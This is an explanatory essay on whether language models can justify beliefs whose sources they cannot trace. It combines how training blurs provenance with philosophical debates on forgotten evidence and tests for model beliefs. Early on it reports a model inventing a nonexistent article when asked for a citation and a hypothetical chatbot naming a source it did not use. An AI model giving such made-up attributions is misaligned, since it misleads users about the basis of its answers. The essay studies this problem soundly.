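# Can a language model justify beliefs whose source it cannot trace?

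## How a language model comes to hold facts without a record of their source

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. The finished model can then answer questions about history, medicine or law without looking anything up, but it keeps no general record of where each item of information came from. People also hold many beliefs whose origins they have forgotten, and philosophers have long argued about such beliefs. More recently, researchers have begun to test what models can report about their own sources and accuracy.

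Suppose a user asks a chatbot, with its search tool switched off, what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and it correctly answers 1889. When the user asks how it knows, it replies that the date comes from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's article on the tower.

A language model asked for a source can invent one. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reproduces a conversation in which LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered a question and, when the user asked for a citation, cited and summarized an article that does not exist. That model is weak by present standards, and a newer one may well name a real article, but that would not show that the model's answer came from the article.

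The Britannica reply is a memory only if it has the right sort of history. The best-known philosophical account of that history is the causal theory of remembering, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published in 1966. Langland-Hassan explains in *Propping up the Causal Theory* that, on this theory, a person remembers an event only if she represents it with some accuracy, she observed it, and her experience of it left a state in her that now helps to produce the representation. Martin and Deutscher use the example of a man named Kent to show why the last condition has to be strict. Kent has an accident, describes it to his friend Gray, and loses all memory of it in a second accident. Gray then tells him what happened. Later Kent forgets that Gray told him and believes he remembers the first accident. His account is accurate, he was there, and the accident caused his account by way of Gray,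 but he has relearned the event and does not remember it.

For the chatbot, the conditions are that the article exists and gives the date, the developers trained the model on it, this training changed the model, and the change helped cause the word "Britannica" to appear in the reply. The first three can hold without the fourth. If the model names Britannica because people often cite encyclopaedias for dates of this kind, it would probably have given the same reply had the developers left the article out, and the reply is a guess, though perhaps a good one. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies a similar test to all statements models make about themselves. Such a statement is evidence for the state it reports only if it is about that very model and has a real connection to that state.

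### What training leaves in the weights

Whether a model could pass such a test depends on how facts get into it. Most arrive in *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage of building a model. Developers gather text from web pages, books, code and archives, cut it into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The predictions depend on the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers mentioned above. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly by continuing the same exercise on sample dialogues in which an assistant answers well. This stage uses far less text. Šekrst gives an example with about 0.6 billion tokens of dialogue, compared with 4 trillion tokens in pretraining. Nobody inspects the model's internal states at this stage, so if the sample answers contain citations, a model can learn to cite without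 being able to check where its information came from.

*Parametric knowledge* is the information a model holds in its weights, also called parameters. The model's *context* is the text it can currently read: the conversation, any documents the user or a search tool has supplied, and its own earlier output. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes both from external stores, such as a searchable collection of documents. When a chatbot searches the web and cites a page it has just loaded, anyone can compare the page with the answer. An answer drawn from parametric knowledge comes with no such page, because of the way training calculates the weights.

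Training proceeds in small steps. At each one the developers' software takes a batch of texts, measures how badly the model predicts them (the *loss*), and computes for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. This list of slopes is the *gradient*. Then it changes all the weights at once:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient over the batch

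In symbols, with θ for the weights, η for the step size, and ℓ(xᵢ; θ) for the loss on text number i out of B:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θₜ)

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in batches of 4,096 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. Each batch therefore held about 16.8 million tokens, and training took roughly 423,000 updates, with a step size of at most 0.0004. A 500-token article about the Eiffel Tower would make up about one part in 33,000 of the tokens averaged over in a single update.

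Suppose two articles give the year 1889. Each contributes a gradient that raises the probability of "1889" after words about the tower's opening, and the two gradients push many of the same weights in the same direction. The weights keep only the total. If a weight has moved by 7 units, the articles may have contributed 3 and 4, or 5 and 2, and nobody can tell which from the total. With thousands of articles, there are many more possible breakdowns.

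The order of the articles matters too. The usual loss pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an article arrives when p is 0.1, the push is proportional to 0.9. If the same article arrives when p has reached 0.95, the push is proportional to 0.05. So even in principle, the amount a model learns from a text can't be specified without saying when in training the text appeared.

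Common optimisers further blur the link between a text and the weight changes it causes, because they mix each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. At the usual setting, a batch's share of that average shrinks by a tenth with every update, falling to about half a percent of its initial size after fifty. Developers can log which text went into which batch, and the developers of the open model OLMo have published their log, but the model itself does not contain this record.

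In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how OLMo learned new facts from one update to the next. They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the training batches as they resumed pretraining from saved intermediate versions of the model. In some runs the model saw the same passage ten times, 100 updates apart; in others it saw paraphrases. The probability of the right words jumped just after each exposure and then fell as training continued on other text, so the model's final knowledge is what remains of many gains that have partly faded. Exact repetition produced a bigger rise and a faster decline than paraphrasing, and by update 2,000 the two methods had reached about the same level.

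A model may also retain a fact without its original wording, which might have been a clue to the source. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on made-up biographies, then tested them with sentence patterns that had not been used for the same person in training. The models could still supply the person's university or employer, so they had learned the fact separately from the sentence, much as one can know that Paris is the capital of France without having a particular sentence in mind.

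Different facts also interfere with each other. In an experiment from *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote twenty facts into a model one after another and examined 327 wrong answers about facts it could no longer produce on request. They found material from a later fact in 225 of them. The repeated writing seems to have damaged the model's abilities more generally, so this figure doesn't measure overlap alone, but facts stored as separate records would be unlikely to mix in this way.

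A rough calculation suggests that a language model's weights could not hold a complete index of its sources. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model they mention, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, could store about 29 billion bits. If the average document ran to 1,000 tokens, there would be 15 billion documents, and the model would have about two bits per document for everything it stores. Pointing to one of those documents takes about 34 bits. The estimate comes from models of at most 1.5 billion weights, and it concerns averages. A model can store passages that recur often in its training data almost word for word, and a partial index remains possible.

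Ordinary training does little to make a language model form even a partial record of where its facts came from. It improves the model's prediction of the next token, and information about which document supplied a date rarely helps with that. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models after standard pretraining as often "oblivious to the source(s)" of their knowledge.

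### Traces of time, and texts that name their source

Training can leave an unintended trace of when a model learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six sets of facts in succession, then examined its *activations*, the temporary values that the network computes while it processes a question. A simple classifier could tell from these values, about 90% of the time, whether a name came from the first set or the last. After thirty further rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, the figure was still about 63%, where chance is 50%. With additional training, the model itself could report the stage of a name it had not practised on, with about 80% accuracy. So the weights can carry faint information about whether the model learned a fact early or late, but this information doesn't indicate which document supplied the fact.

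The more familiar exception is a text that names its own source. If many pages contain "according to the census, the town has 12,000 inhabitants", a model can learn the link to the census along with the figure. Khalifa and colleagues applied this idea by writing an identifier into each of 100,000 synthetic documents. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of source was correct for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, on documents it had not practised citing. A single identifier at the start or end of the document worked poorly unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document first. Apparently, even an explicit label has to be close to the fact it belongs to. Developers must also add such labels during training, because they cannot be added to a finished model, as *DebugLM* (2026) notes of a related scheme.

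The knowledge a model gains in this way is like knowing a citation. A student can know that the theory of natural selection goes with Darwin's 1859 book without ever having opened it. The citation can also misstate where the model got its information. Suppose a blogger misreads a census table and writes "according to the census" above the wrong number. A model trained on the blog may repeat both the number and the attribution, even though its information came from the blog and was never in the census.

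### Knowing a fact and remembering an episode

Psychologists describe this contrast with terms Endel Tulving proposed in 1972. They call memory for facts *semantic memory* and memory for events one has lived through *episodic memory*. In an example from *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025), someone who recalls a trip to Paris uses episodic memory, while someone who recalls that Paris is the capital of France uses semantic memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, defines semantic memory as covering information "not tied to a specific episode", a description that fits parametric knowledge well.

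Semantic memory can include facts about one's own past as well as facts about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Memory* (2017) gives the example of a person who knows that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents told him later. A model that correctly states that its developers trained it on Wikipedia may likewise have learned this from text about language models.

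On the view of human memory that has gradually become dominant, people do not store a separate trace of each experience either. Experiences change the strengths of connections in a network, and many experiences change the same connections. The philosopher Robins has objected that if traces overlap in this way, the causal theory of memory cannot pick out the one event a person is remembering. A possible answer is that a distinct pattern of activity can still arise at the moment of recall. This answer helps little with the chatbot, because a distinct pattern for "the Britannica article" would show what the reply is about but not whether training on that article produced it. Langland-Hassan accepts that one trace can serve many events and looks for the right causal link in the larger process of reconstruction. If that approach works for people, overlapping weight changes alone do not rule out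 that a model could remember a source, but someone would have to demonstrate the link in each case.

### Three separate questions

Here, "belief" means a stable state that guides what a model outputs and does. We discuss later whether such a state deserves the word. We can ask of any such belief where it came from, whether it is justified (reasonable to hold, though not necessarily true), and whether its holder can tell.

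The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Memory* begins with a friend who asks how you know that a strange event really happened. The natural answer is "I saw it," but having seen something in the past does not by itself explain why it is reasonable to believe it now, because memory has to connect the past experience to the present belief.

A correct answer also doesn't reveal its source. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared what models of the OLMo 2 family get right with what their training data contained. The largest model correctly answered 83% of multiple-choice questions on academic material from its training data, so exposure to the material didn't guarantee a correct answer. It also chose the right option for about 44% of one set of questions on news events after its release. No training text could have reported those events, and the researchers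 had already removed every question that any of three models could answer without seeing the options. The model presumably got these questions right through lucky guesses and inference from older knowledge.

In the Eiffel Tower exchange, the three questions can have different answers. Suppose the developers find from their logs that the date reached the model through thousands of web pages, most of them copied from accurate reference works, and that the Britannica article was never in the training data. The belief then has a respectable origin. Many philosophers would call it justified because it was formed in a way that usually leads to truths, though others would ask for something the model itself could offer in its support. But the model named the wrong source, so it cannot tell where the belief came from. Suppose instead that the date is for a museum that does not exist, and that the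 only text about the museum is a hoax page that prints its own name in every sentence. If the model names that page as its source, its report is accurate even though the belief rests on a hoax.

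## Whether a belief stays justified after its evidence is forgotten

The Eiffel Tower example has close parallels in human life. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, says that he believes in fainting goats but cannot recall how he learned of them. Most people have many such beliefs. They once had evidence for them, perhaps very good evidence, but have forgotten it. Philosophers call this *forgotten evidence*, and they disagree about whether such beliefs are still justified and, if so, what justifies them.

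The standard example comes from Alvin Goldman's 1999 paper *Internalism Exposed*. Sally comes to believe that broccoli is good for one's health after reading it in the science pages of the New York Times. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across nothing that confirms or undermines the claim. Goldman judges that her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it. In a second version, Sally's present state of mind is the same, but she read the claim in the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid that Goldman takes to be unreliable. He judges that her belief in this case is not justified. Feldman and Conee quote both cases and try to answer them in *Internalism Defended* (2001), and much of the later debate goes back to this exchange.

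Goldman argues against *internalism*, the view that justification depends only on the believer's mental life. Some internalists are stricter and count only what the believer can become aware of. On Feldman and Conee's version, if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent. In one of their supporting examples, two men in an air-conditioned hotel lobby have read in yesterday's paper that today will be very warm. One of them steps outside and feels the heat, and his belief becomes better justified than his friend's. The weather is the same for both men, so the difference must come from his experience of it. *Externalists* think that facts outside a person's mental life, such as how reliable her newspaper was, can also affect how well justified her beliefs are.

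The argument from the newspaper case runs as follows:

1. Sally's belief about broccoli is justified now.
2. If internalism is true, something in her present mental life must justify it.
3. Her original evidence is no longer part of her mental life.
4. Nothing else in her present mental life is enough to justify it.
5. So internalism is false.

Premise 3 is part of the story, and the tabloid case is meant to support premise 4. Whatever an internalist finds in Sally's mind to justify her belief, such as a feeling of certainty, is also in the mind of the Sally who read the tabloid. If it were enough, her belief would be justified too, and Goldman thinks it clearly isn't. The two cases also count more directly against the claim about duplicates, because the two Sallies are mentally alike and, if Goldman is right, only one of them has a justified belief.

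### Support in the present

When Sally thinks about broccoli, she seems to remember that it is healthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Pollock held that this experience of *seeming recollection* gives a person *prima facie* justification, which holds unless she has reason for doubt. An internalist who agrees can reject premise 4.

Feldman and Conee find no fatal flaw in this answer, and one of their examples shows why it is attractive. Hilary's captors have removed his brain, put it in a vat, and given him a false memory of eating oatmeal for breakfast yesterday. His belief that he ate it is well justified if the memory is vivid and the breakfast typical for him, but poorly justified if the memory is faint, he finds oatmeal distasteful, and he can't think why he would have eaten it. The memory is false in both cases, so the difference in justification seems to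 come from what remembering is like for him.

One worry is that everything a person believes seems true to her, so every belief would come with its own justification. Alvin Plantinga raised a similar worry about the "felt attractiveness" of simple arithmetic. Feldman and Conee reply that people believe many things reluctantly, because the reasons leave them no choice, and believe others out of fear. Even when the feeling is present, it may be weak evidence, and stronger opposing evidence can outweigh it.

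A harder problem is that Sally seems to recollect the fact about broccoli only while she is thinking about it. At any moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs are out of mind, yet many still appear to be justified. Philosophers call the task of explaining this the *problem of stored beliefs*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* uses an example to distinguish it from the problem of forgotten evidence, with which it is easily confused. A tired guest at a noisy party hears that someone is from Santa Fe, believes it, and immediately forgets that the person told him. He has lost his evidence while still thinking about the belief. Someone can also have good evidence in memory for a belief she isn't thinking about.

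Goldman, in *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism?*, combines the two problems in one example. Ichabod formed a belief ten years ago on excellent evidence. He has since forgotten the evidence, and at noon today he isn't thinking about the matter. He has no experience of recollection at noon, yet Goldman finds it obvious that the belief is justified. If it weren't, people would know very little at any given moment, because almost everything they know is stored in memory.

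Feldman and Conee have a different answer for internalists who count unconscious states. A normal adult in Sally's position has plenty of other evidence. She has often heard that vegetables are healthy, and she knows that her memory is usually right about this sort of thing. If she had no such information and no reason to trust her memory, they doubt that her belief would be justified. So they reject premise 4 if Sally has this other evidence, and premise 1 if she doesn't.

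To test this, Goldman supposes that a psychologist falsely persuades Ichabod that his memory has deteriorated. Ichabod then has no reason to trust his memory and some reason not to, so on Feldman and Conee's view his belief should no longer be justified. Goldman is unwilling to accept this, because Ichabod acquired the belief properly and has in fact retained it reliably. He suggests that we may be confusing two things. Ichabod is not justified in believing *that his belief is justified*, but it doesn't follow that the belief itself is unjustified. The distinction is sound, but the example is still a difficult one for Goldman, because someone who hears from a clinician that his memory is failing and carries on trusting it does seem unreasonable. Goldman partly concedes this when he allows that the psychologist's testimony may outweigh the points in Ichabod's favour. But he insists that the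 belief's good origin still counts towards its justification, which Feldman and Conee cannot accept.

Another account of stored beliefs appeals to what a person is ready to recall. *Lecture 23* (2025), a handout for a Harvard epistemology course, describes this as an option even for internalists who count only conscious states as justification. They can call a stored belief justified in a secondary sense if the person would be in conscious states that justify it when she considered the matter. Other philosophers go further and hold that the *disposition to recollect* something, or the readiness to bring it to mind, justifies believing it now.

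Goldman objected to an earlier proposal of this type with the example of a train passenger who has just woken from a nap and not yet opened his eyes. The passenger is disposed to have experiences that would support many beliefs about the landscape, since he need only open his eyes, but he isn't yet justified in holding those beliefs. Feldman and Conee answer that the passenger can easily acquire evidence but doesn't have it yet, whereas a person with a stored memory already has the evidence.

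That answer works well for someone who has stored her reasons, but less well for Sally, who has lost hers. She has stored only the belief that broccoli is healthy, and it is hard to see how being disposed to recall that belief is evidence that it is true. McGrath and Senor have both raised this problem. McGrath also argues that if such dispositions justified beliefs, people would be justified in some cases of forgetting where intuitively they aren't.

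### Letting the past count

Not every internalist accepts the word "present" in premise 2. Barnett, in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, distinguishes three positions. *Cartesian* internalists hold that only a person's current conscious states affect whether her beliefs are justified. *Synchronic* internalists include all her current mental states, conscious or not. *Diachronic* internalists also include her past mental states, so they can deny premise 2 and still hold that nothing outside the mind matters.

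The best-known theory of the diachronic kind is *epistemic conservatism*, which Gilbert Harman defended in 1986 and Matthew McGrath has developed since. According to this theory, a person who believes something has prima facie justification for continuing to believe it. If Sally believed a moment ago that broccoli is healthy, and she has no reason to stop, her belief is justified now. She doesn't need to remember her evidence or even be thinking about broccoli, so the theory also covers stored beliefs. McGrath describes beliefs in memory that don't rest on other beliefs as "innocent until proven guilty".

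Critics have objected that this makes justification too easy to accumulate. Suppose Sally still has the newspaper article in front of her. If her past belief also gives her a reason, she seems to have two reasons when she should have only one, and her belief gains support merely because she has held it for a while. McGrath replies that two sufficient sources of justification don't have to produce a stronger justification. They may only make it harder to defeat. Poston avoids the problem by letting past belief count only when the person has no evidence for or against the proposition. These replies deal with the double counting, but the theory still allows a past belief to count even if it was unreasonable.

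Goldman accepts all of premises 1 to 4, and the conclusion with them. He is a *reliabilist*: he holds that a belief is justified if a process that tends to yield true beliefs formed and kept it. Memory needs a slightly different standard from eyesight, because it works on beliefs a person already has. A flawless memory that receives nothing but falsehoods will return nothing but falsehoods, and this would not be a fault of the memory. So Goldman asks only for *conditional reliability*, which means that the beliefs memory returns are mostly true if the beliefs that went in were true:

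P(the belief is true later | it was true when stored) is high.

If a belief was justified when it was stored, and the process that preserves it is conditionally reliable, then the belief is still justified when it is recalled.

An example with invented figures shows how this separates the two Sallies. Suppose the newspaper's health claims are right 95% of the time, the tabloid's are right 40% of the time, and Sally's memory preserves a true belief 98% of the time. If we ignore the rare memory errors that turn a false belief into a true one, a belief from the newspaper has a 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 93% chance of being true a year later, and a belief from the tabloid has a 0.40 × 0.98 ≈ 39% chance. Her memory is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what she read.

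The theory therefore gives the verdicts Goldman wanted, and it handles Ichabod's stored belief in the same way. But it makes justification depend on facts the believer may be unable to check. Sally can't use the difference between 93% and 39% to decide whether to keep her belief about broccoli, because she doesn't know which figure applies to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that reliabilists who rely on the theory have to show that human memory is reliable.

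### When the holder forgets a reason for doubt

A *defeater* is a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. Sally had one when she read about broccoli in the tabloid, because she had reason to distrust the paper, so her belief was unjustified. A year later she has forgotten the tabloid but kept the belief. The *problem of forgotten defeat* is that if seeming recollection, background evidence or past belief can justify what she now thinks, her belief seems to have become justified because she forgot the defeater.

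Many philosophers find that result unacceptable. Jackson (2011) summarized the objection as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that what memory returns is no better than what it received. Senor also denies that retaining a belief is enough to make it justified. He argues by parity that since Sally's belief doesn't lose its justification when she forgets good evidence for it, a belief shouldn't gain justification when someone forgets the evidence against it.

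Feldman and Conee admit that their position may sound odd at first. They argue that Sally's general carefulness about sources already gave her some reason to trust whatever she remembers. Her memory of the tabloid cancelled that support, so forgetting the tabloid restores the support rather than creating it. They compare her with a Sally who remembers that she got the idea from the National Enquirer and believes it anyway. The Sally who remembers is surely less reasonable.

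In a variant of the case, Sally believes that broccoli is healthy, which she read in a tabloid, and that peas are healthy, which she read in the New York Times. She has forgotten both sources, and she correctly believes that she nearly always gets such information from trustworthy places. On Goldman's view, her belief about peas is justified and her belief about broccoli is not. But she has nothing to go on that distinguishes the two, and it would be bizarre for her to give up one and keep the other.

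Feldman and Conee explain why the tabloid still seems to matter by distinguishing justification from knowledge. A justified belief that is true only by luck isn't knowledge. Suppose someone sees a man in a postal uniform and concludes that the mail is about to arrive. The man is only trying on a Halloween costume, but the regular carrier happens to be around the corner. The belief is justified and true, but the person doesn't know that the mail is coming. Philosophers call such examples *Gettier cases*. On Feldman and Conee's account, Sally's belief that broccoli is healthy is another. She reasonably but wrongly thinks she learned it from a good source, and the belief happens to be true.

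Lackey takes the same side, arguing that someone who knows she is a careful believer has a reason to trust a memory of uncertain origin, even if she has forgotten a defeater for it. She also challenges the parity argument, because forgetting evidence and forgetting a defeater can have different effects. Someone who forgets her evidence may have other support to replace it, but forgetting a defeater may leave her with no remaining reason to doubt the belief.

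McGrath, and Feldman in a later paper, ask the critics what Sally should do instead. She can believe that broccoli is healthy, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment. She has no evidence that it is unhealthy, so she should not disbelieve it. Suspending judgment would mean dropping a belief that she seems to remember and has no reason to doubt, so belief is the only option left. The argument does not cover someone who recalls that she once had a strong objection to her belief but not what it was, because she still has a reason for doubt.

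Senor's parity argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that forgetting good evidence does not make a belief any less justified. BonJour and Kelly have argued that it does, since a person who once had overwhelming evidence and has forgotten all of it should probably be a little less confident than before. Jackson's slogan is harder to dismiss, because it is plainly right when applied to the chance that a belief is true. Forgetting the tabloid does not raise the figure of 39%. But Feldman and Conee can agree, because they are asking what it is reasonable for Sally to believe given the evidence she now has. Much of the disagreement is over whether "justified" should refer to this or to the chance that the belief is true.

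Reliabilists can't simply assume that a badly formed belief stays unjustified in memory either. In a later argument reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frise points out that human memory often reconstructs information as well as storing it. Suppose a person has kept a belief that she formed badly, and her memory now independently reconstructs the same belief by a generally reliable process. By the reliabilist's standard, the belief is now justified despite how she first formed it.

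### Keeping justification and creating it

Reliabilists and conservatives both accept a principle that Frise calls *preservationism*, which holds that if a person formed a justified belief and has retained it in memory, it is still prima facie justified. Frise found that nobody had challenged this orthodoxy for over forty years. Part of the reason may be that writers also use "preservationism" for another thesis, which Frise calls *anti-generativism*. It holds that memory can never create justification, and that a remembered belief is at best as justified as it was when it entered memory.

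Neither thesis implies the other. A philosopher could hold that memory always preserves a belief's justification and sometimes adds more, or that it never adds any and often loses what the belief had. Jackson's slogan is only about whether memory creates justification, so a philosopher can reject it and still think that Sally's good evidence from the newspaper keeps her belief justified today.

Philosophers who think memory can create justification, called *generativists*, often cite details that a person saw but did not notice. For example, a witness to an accident realises only that evening that one of the cars had its lights off. She had no such belief at the time, so there was no justified belief for memory to preserve, yet her new belief seems justified. Bernecker replies that her perception had already given her good grounds for the belief, and that she merely formed it that evening.

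A stronger case for generativism comes from psychology. Most researchers now think that remembering an event normally involves building a new representation, partly from background knowledge. If that process is reliable, a reliabilist has reason to count some of the resulting new beliefs as justified. The same research also creates a difficulty for preservationism. If memory usually alters what it holds, few beliefs survive exactly as a person acquired them, so a principle about preserved beliefs will apply less often than its supporters expected.

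In his own challenge, Frise grants that memory preserves beliefs. In one example, Brown read a textbook called *United States History* years ago and formed a justified belief from it. She still holds the belief but has forgotten its connection to the book. Today she learns that most of the book is false. Is her old belief still justified?

If Brown's belief is no longer justified, she loses her justification while a woman with exactly the same mind keeps hers, because that woman learned the same fact from a different book, *American History*. Both women discover that *United States History* is unreliable, and neither sees any connection with the belief. People remember few of their sources, so if Brown does lose her justification, anyone who learned that a book was unreliable might lose her justification for dozens of beliefs without being able to tell which.

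It is also odd to say that Brown's belief is still justified. She could not reasonably form the belief today from a book she knows to be unreliable, yet she could keep it because she formed it from that book earlier. Frise calls this *grandfathering*, after the practice of exempting existing cases from a new rule. Her belief would also stay justified only because she has forgotten where it came from. Those who complain about forgotten defeat wanted to rule out that kind of benefit from forgetting, and many of them are preservationists.

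This dilemma is most damaging for philosophers who, like Goldman, recommend preservationism partly because it avoids the problem of forgotten defeat. McGrath can more easily accept that Brown is still justified, because he never thought forgetting had to leave justification unchanged, and a conservative can also explain why badly formed beliefs may later become justified.

In another of Frise's examples, three men have the same well-founded belief in memory, and someone asks each of them about it. The first recalls the answer vively, the second recalls it dimly, and the third can't recall it at all, though the belief is still in his memory and would come back to him later. The second man seems less justified than the first. But if memory keeps a belief's justification whether or not the person can recall the belief at that moment, the third man is as justified as the first. He would then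 be better justified than the second, which is hard to believe.

A preservationist could say that failing to recall a belief also reduces its justification. Frise thinks the most promising explanation is that justification from memory requires a disposition to recall the belief, and the man's failure to recall it gives him reason to doubt that he has that disposition. But if every justified memory belief comes with such a disposition, Conee and Feldman's theory that the disposition itself justifies the belief is simpler, and the belief's history seems to add nothing. Frise doesn't claim that their theory is true, and it still faces the objection that it is unclear why a disposition should be evidence.

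### Whether the past matters in its own right

These disputes reflect a more general disagreement about whether the past can directly affect justification. On a *time-slice* theory, a person's justification at a given moment depends directly only on how things are at that moment. The past matters only through what it has left behind, such as the evidence she still has. On a *historical* theory, the past can matter directly, even if it has left no trace in her present state of mind. Most internalists prefer time-slice theories and most externalists prefer historical ones, but conservatism is an exception because it is an internalist theory on which the past matters.

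Frise tests historical theories with a thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Ric is an ordinary man with many justified beliefs in memory. An evil demon creates Vic, an exact mental duplicate of Ric with the same stored beliefs and apparent memories but no past. The question is whether Vic's beliefs are justified too.

Conservatives can explain why Ric's beliefs are justified, because he held them a moment ago. Vic's mind is identical to Ric's, but he had no beliefs before he was created, so conservatism gives him no justification at that instant. An instant later he has a past belief, and conservatism gives him justification although nothing in his mind has changed. Preservationists have similar trouble, since Vic never formed a justified belief that his memory could preserve. If they say he is unjustified, then two people with identical minds differ in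 justification through no fault in either one's thinking. If they say he is justified, they need another explanation, which might have worked for Ric as well.

To avoid this problem, Huemer suggests that perhaps a belief can be stored only if the person has at some time consciously held it, so Vic has no stored beliefs yet. Frise replies that memory regularly changes information as it stores it, and that if people believe the results, they have many stored beliefs they never consciously considered.

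Supporters of historical theories also argue from duplicates. Suppose two people add up the same long column of figures and get the same total, one by making no mistakes and the other by misreading an entry and then making a slip that happens to cancel the error. Both then forget every step, and their minds are now alike in every way that matters. Kelly argues from a similar pair that only the person who reasoned correctly is justified in believing the result. Tyler Burge has stressed that all extended reasoning relies on memory. By the last line of a long calculation, nobody is still thinking about the reasons for the first, so the support for the early steps seems to come from the past.

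Kelly's familiar example of the sum isn't clearly a safer guide than the strange example of Vic. A time-slice theorist can treat the careless adder as Feldman and Conee treat Sally and her tabloid: he is justified in trusting the total, but he doesn't know it, because only luck makes it correct. The example then shows that the past affects knowledge, but not that it affects justification. The conservative can't make a similar move about Vic, because the problem there is that a man who seems justified comes out as unjustified.

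The theories therefore differ in what they require from the past, and in which of three women with the same present state of mind they classify as justified: the Sally who read the newspaper, the Sally who read the tabloid, and a duplicate who has just come into existence.

| Theory | Needed from the past | Newspaper | Tabloid | New duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present recollection or background evidence (Feldman and Conee) | Nothing | Justified | Justified, but not knowledge | Justified |
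| Epistemic conservatism (Harman, McGrath) | Prior belief, good or bad | Justified | Justified once she forgets the reason for doubt | Not yet; justified a moment later |
| Memory keeps justification and cannot create it | Good original evidence | Justified | Not justified | Not justified by memory |
| Reliabilism (Goldman) | A reliable process of forming and keeping the belief | Justified | Not justified | Depends on how reliable the process that created her beliefs was |

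## Whether a reliable process is enough to justify a model's beliefs

Reliabilism looks like the theory most likely to favour the chatbot in the Eiffel Tower example. On Goldman's view, Sally needn't remember the newspaper or be able to explain why her belief about broccoli is probably true, so a model's lack of a record of its sources need not count against it either. But the theory requires a belief and a process that usually leads to true beliefs, and both are harder to establish for a language model than for Sally.

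### Whether a model has beliefs

A language model might keep track of which claims are true because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to critics who argue that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next token. They say this argument confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, yet people keep track of the truth about many things because doing so helps.

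Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside a model to find out whether it has beliefs. Researchers can record the model's activations while it processes many true and false sentences, then train a *probe*, a small separate program, to tell the two groups apart. A successful probe may be detecting the model's representation of sentences as true or false, or something else. They therefore propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, which a model can meet to varying degrees.

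Their criterion of *accuracy* requires that the beliefs a probe reads from the model are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. This is too weak on its own. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

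*Coherence* requires that a model which believes a claim also disbelieves its negation, and that rewording the claim doesn't change whether the model believes it. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe both that it is even and that it is odd. But other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are about as coherent as truth.

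*Uniformity* means that the same internal marker works for cities, numbers and every other subject. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this, as the marker seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Finally, *use* requires the model to rely on the marker when it produces text. Suppose researchers reverse the marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry", and the model then advises someone to take a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella. That would be evidence that the marker had been guiding its advice.

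Real models are not always coherent. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) report that Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. But many people would give the same three answers, and few philosophers would conclude that they have no beliefs about platypuses. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful.

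Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true. Developers could in principle train a model only on falsehoods, and its beliefs would then be false but well supported by everything it had read. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness might be the more appealing standard philosophically, but they chose truth because it is easier to test and because true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. A model could therefore meet all four of their criteria without anyone having shown that its beliefs are justified. The accuracy test gives some evidence of reliability, but only on the settled, obvious facts that testers can use.

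Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets their criteria. In a more recent survey, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude that language models do represent the world. One of their main examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But most theories of belief also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have these suggestive but inconclusive.

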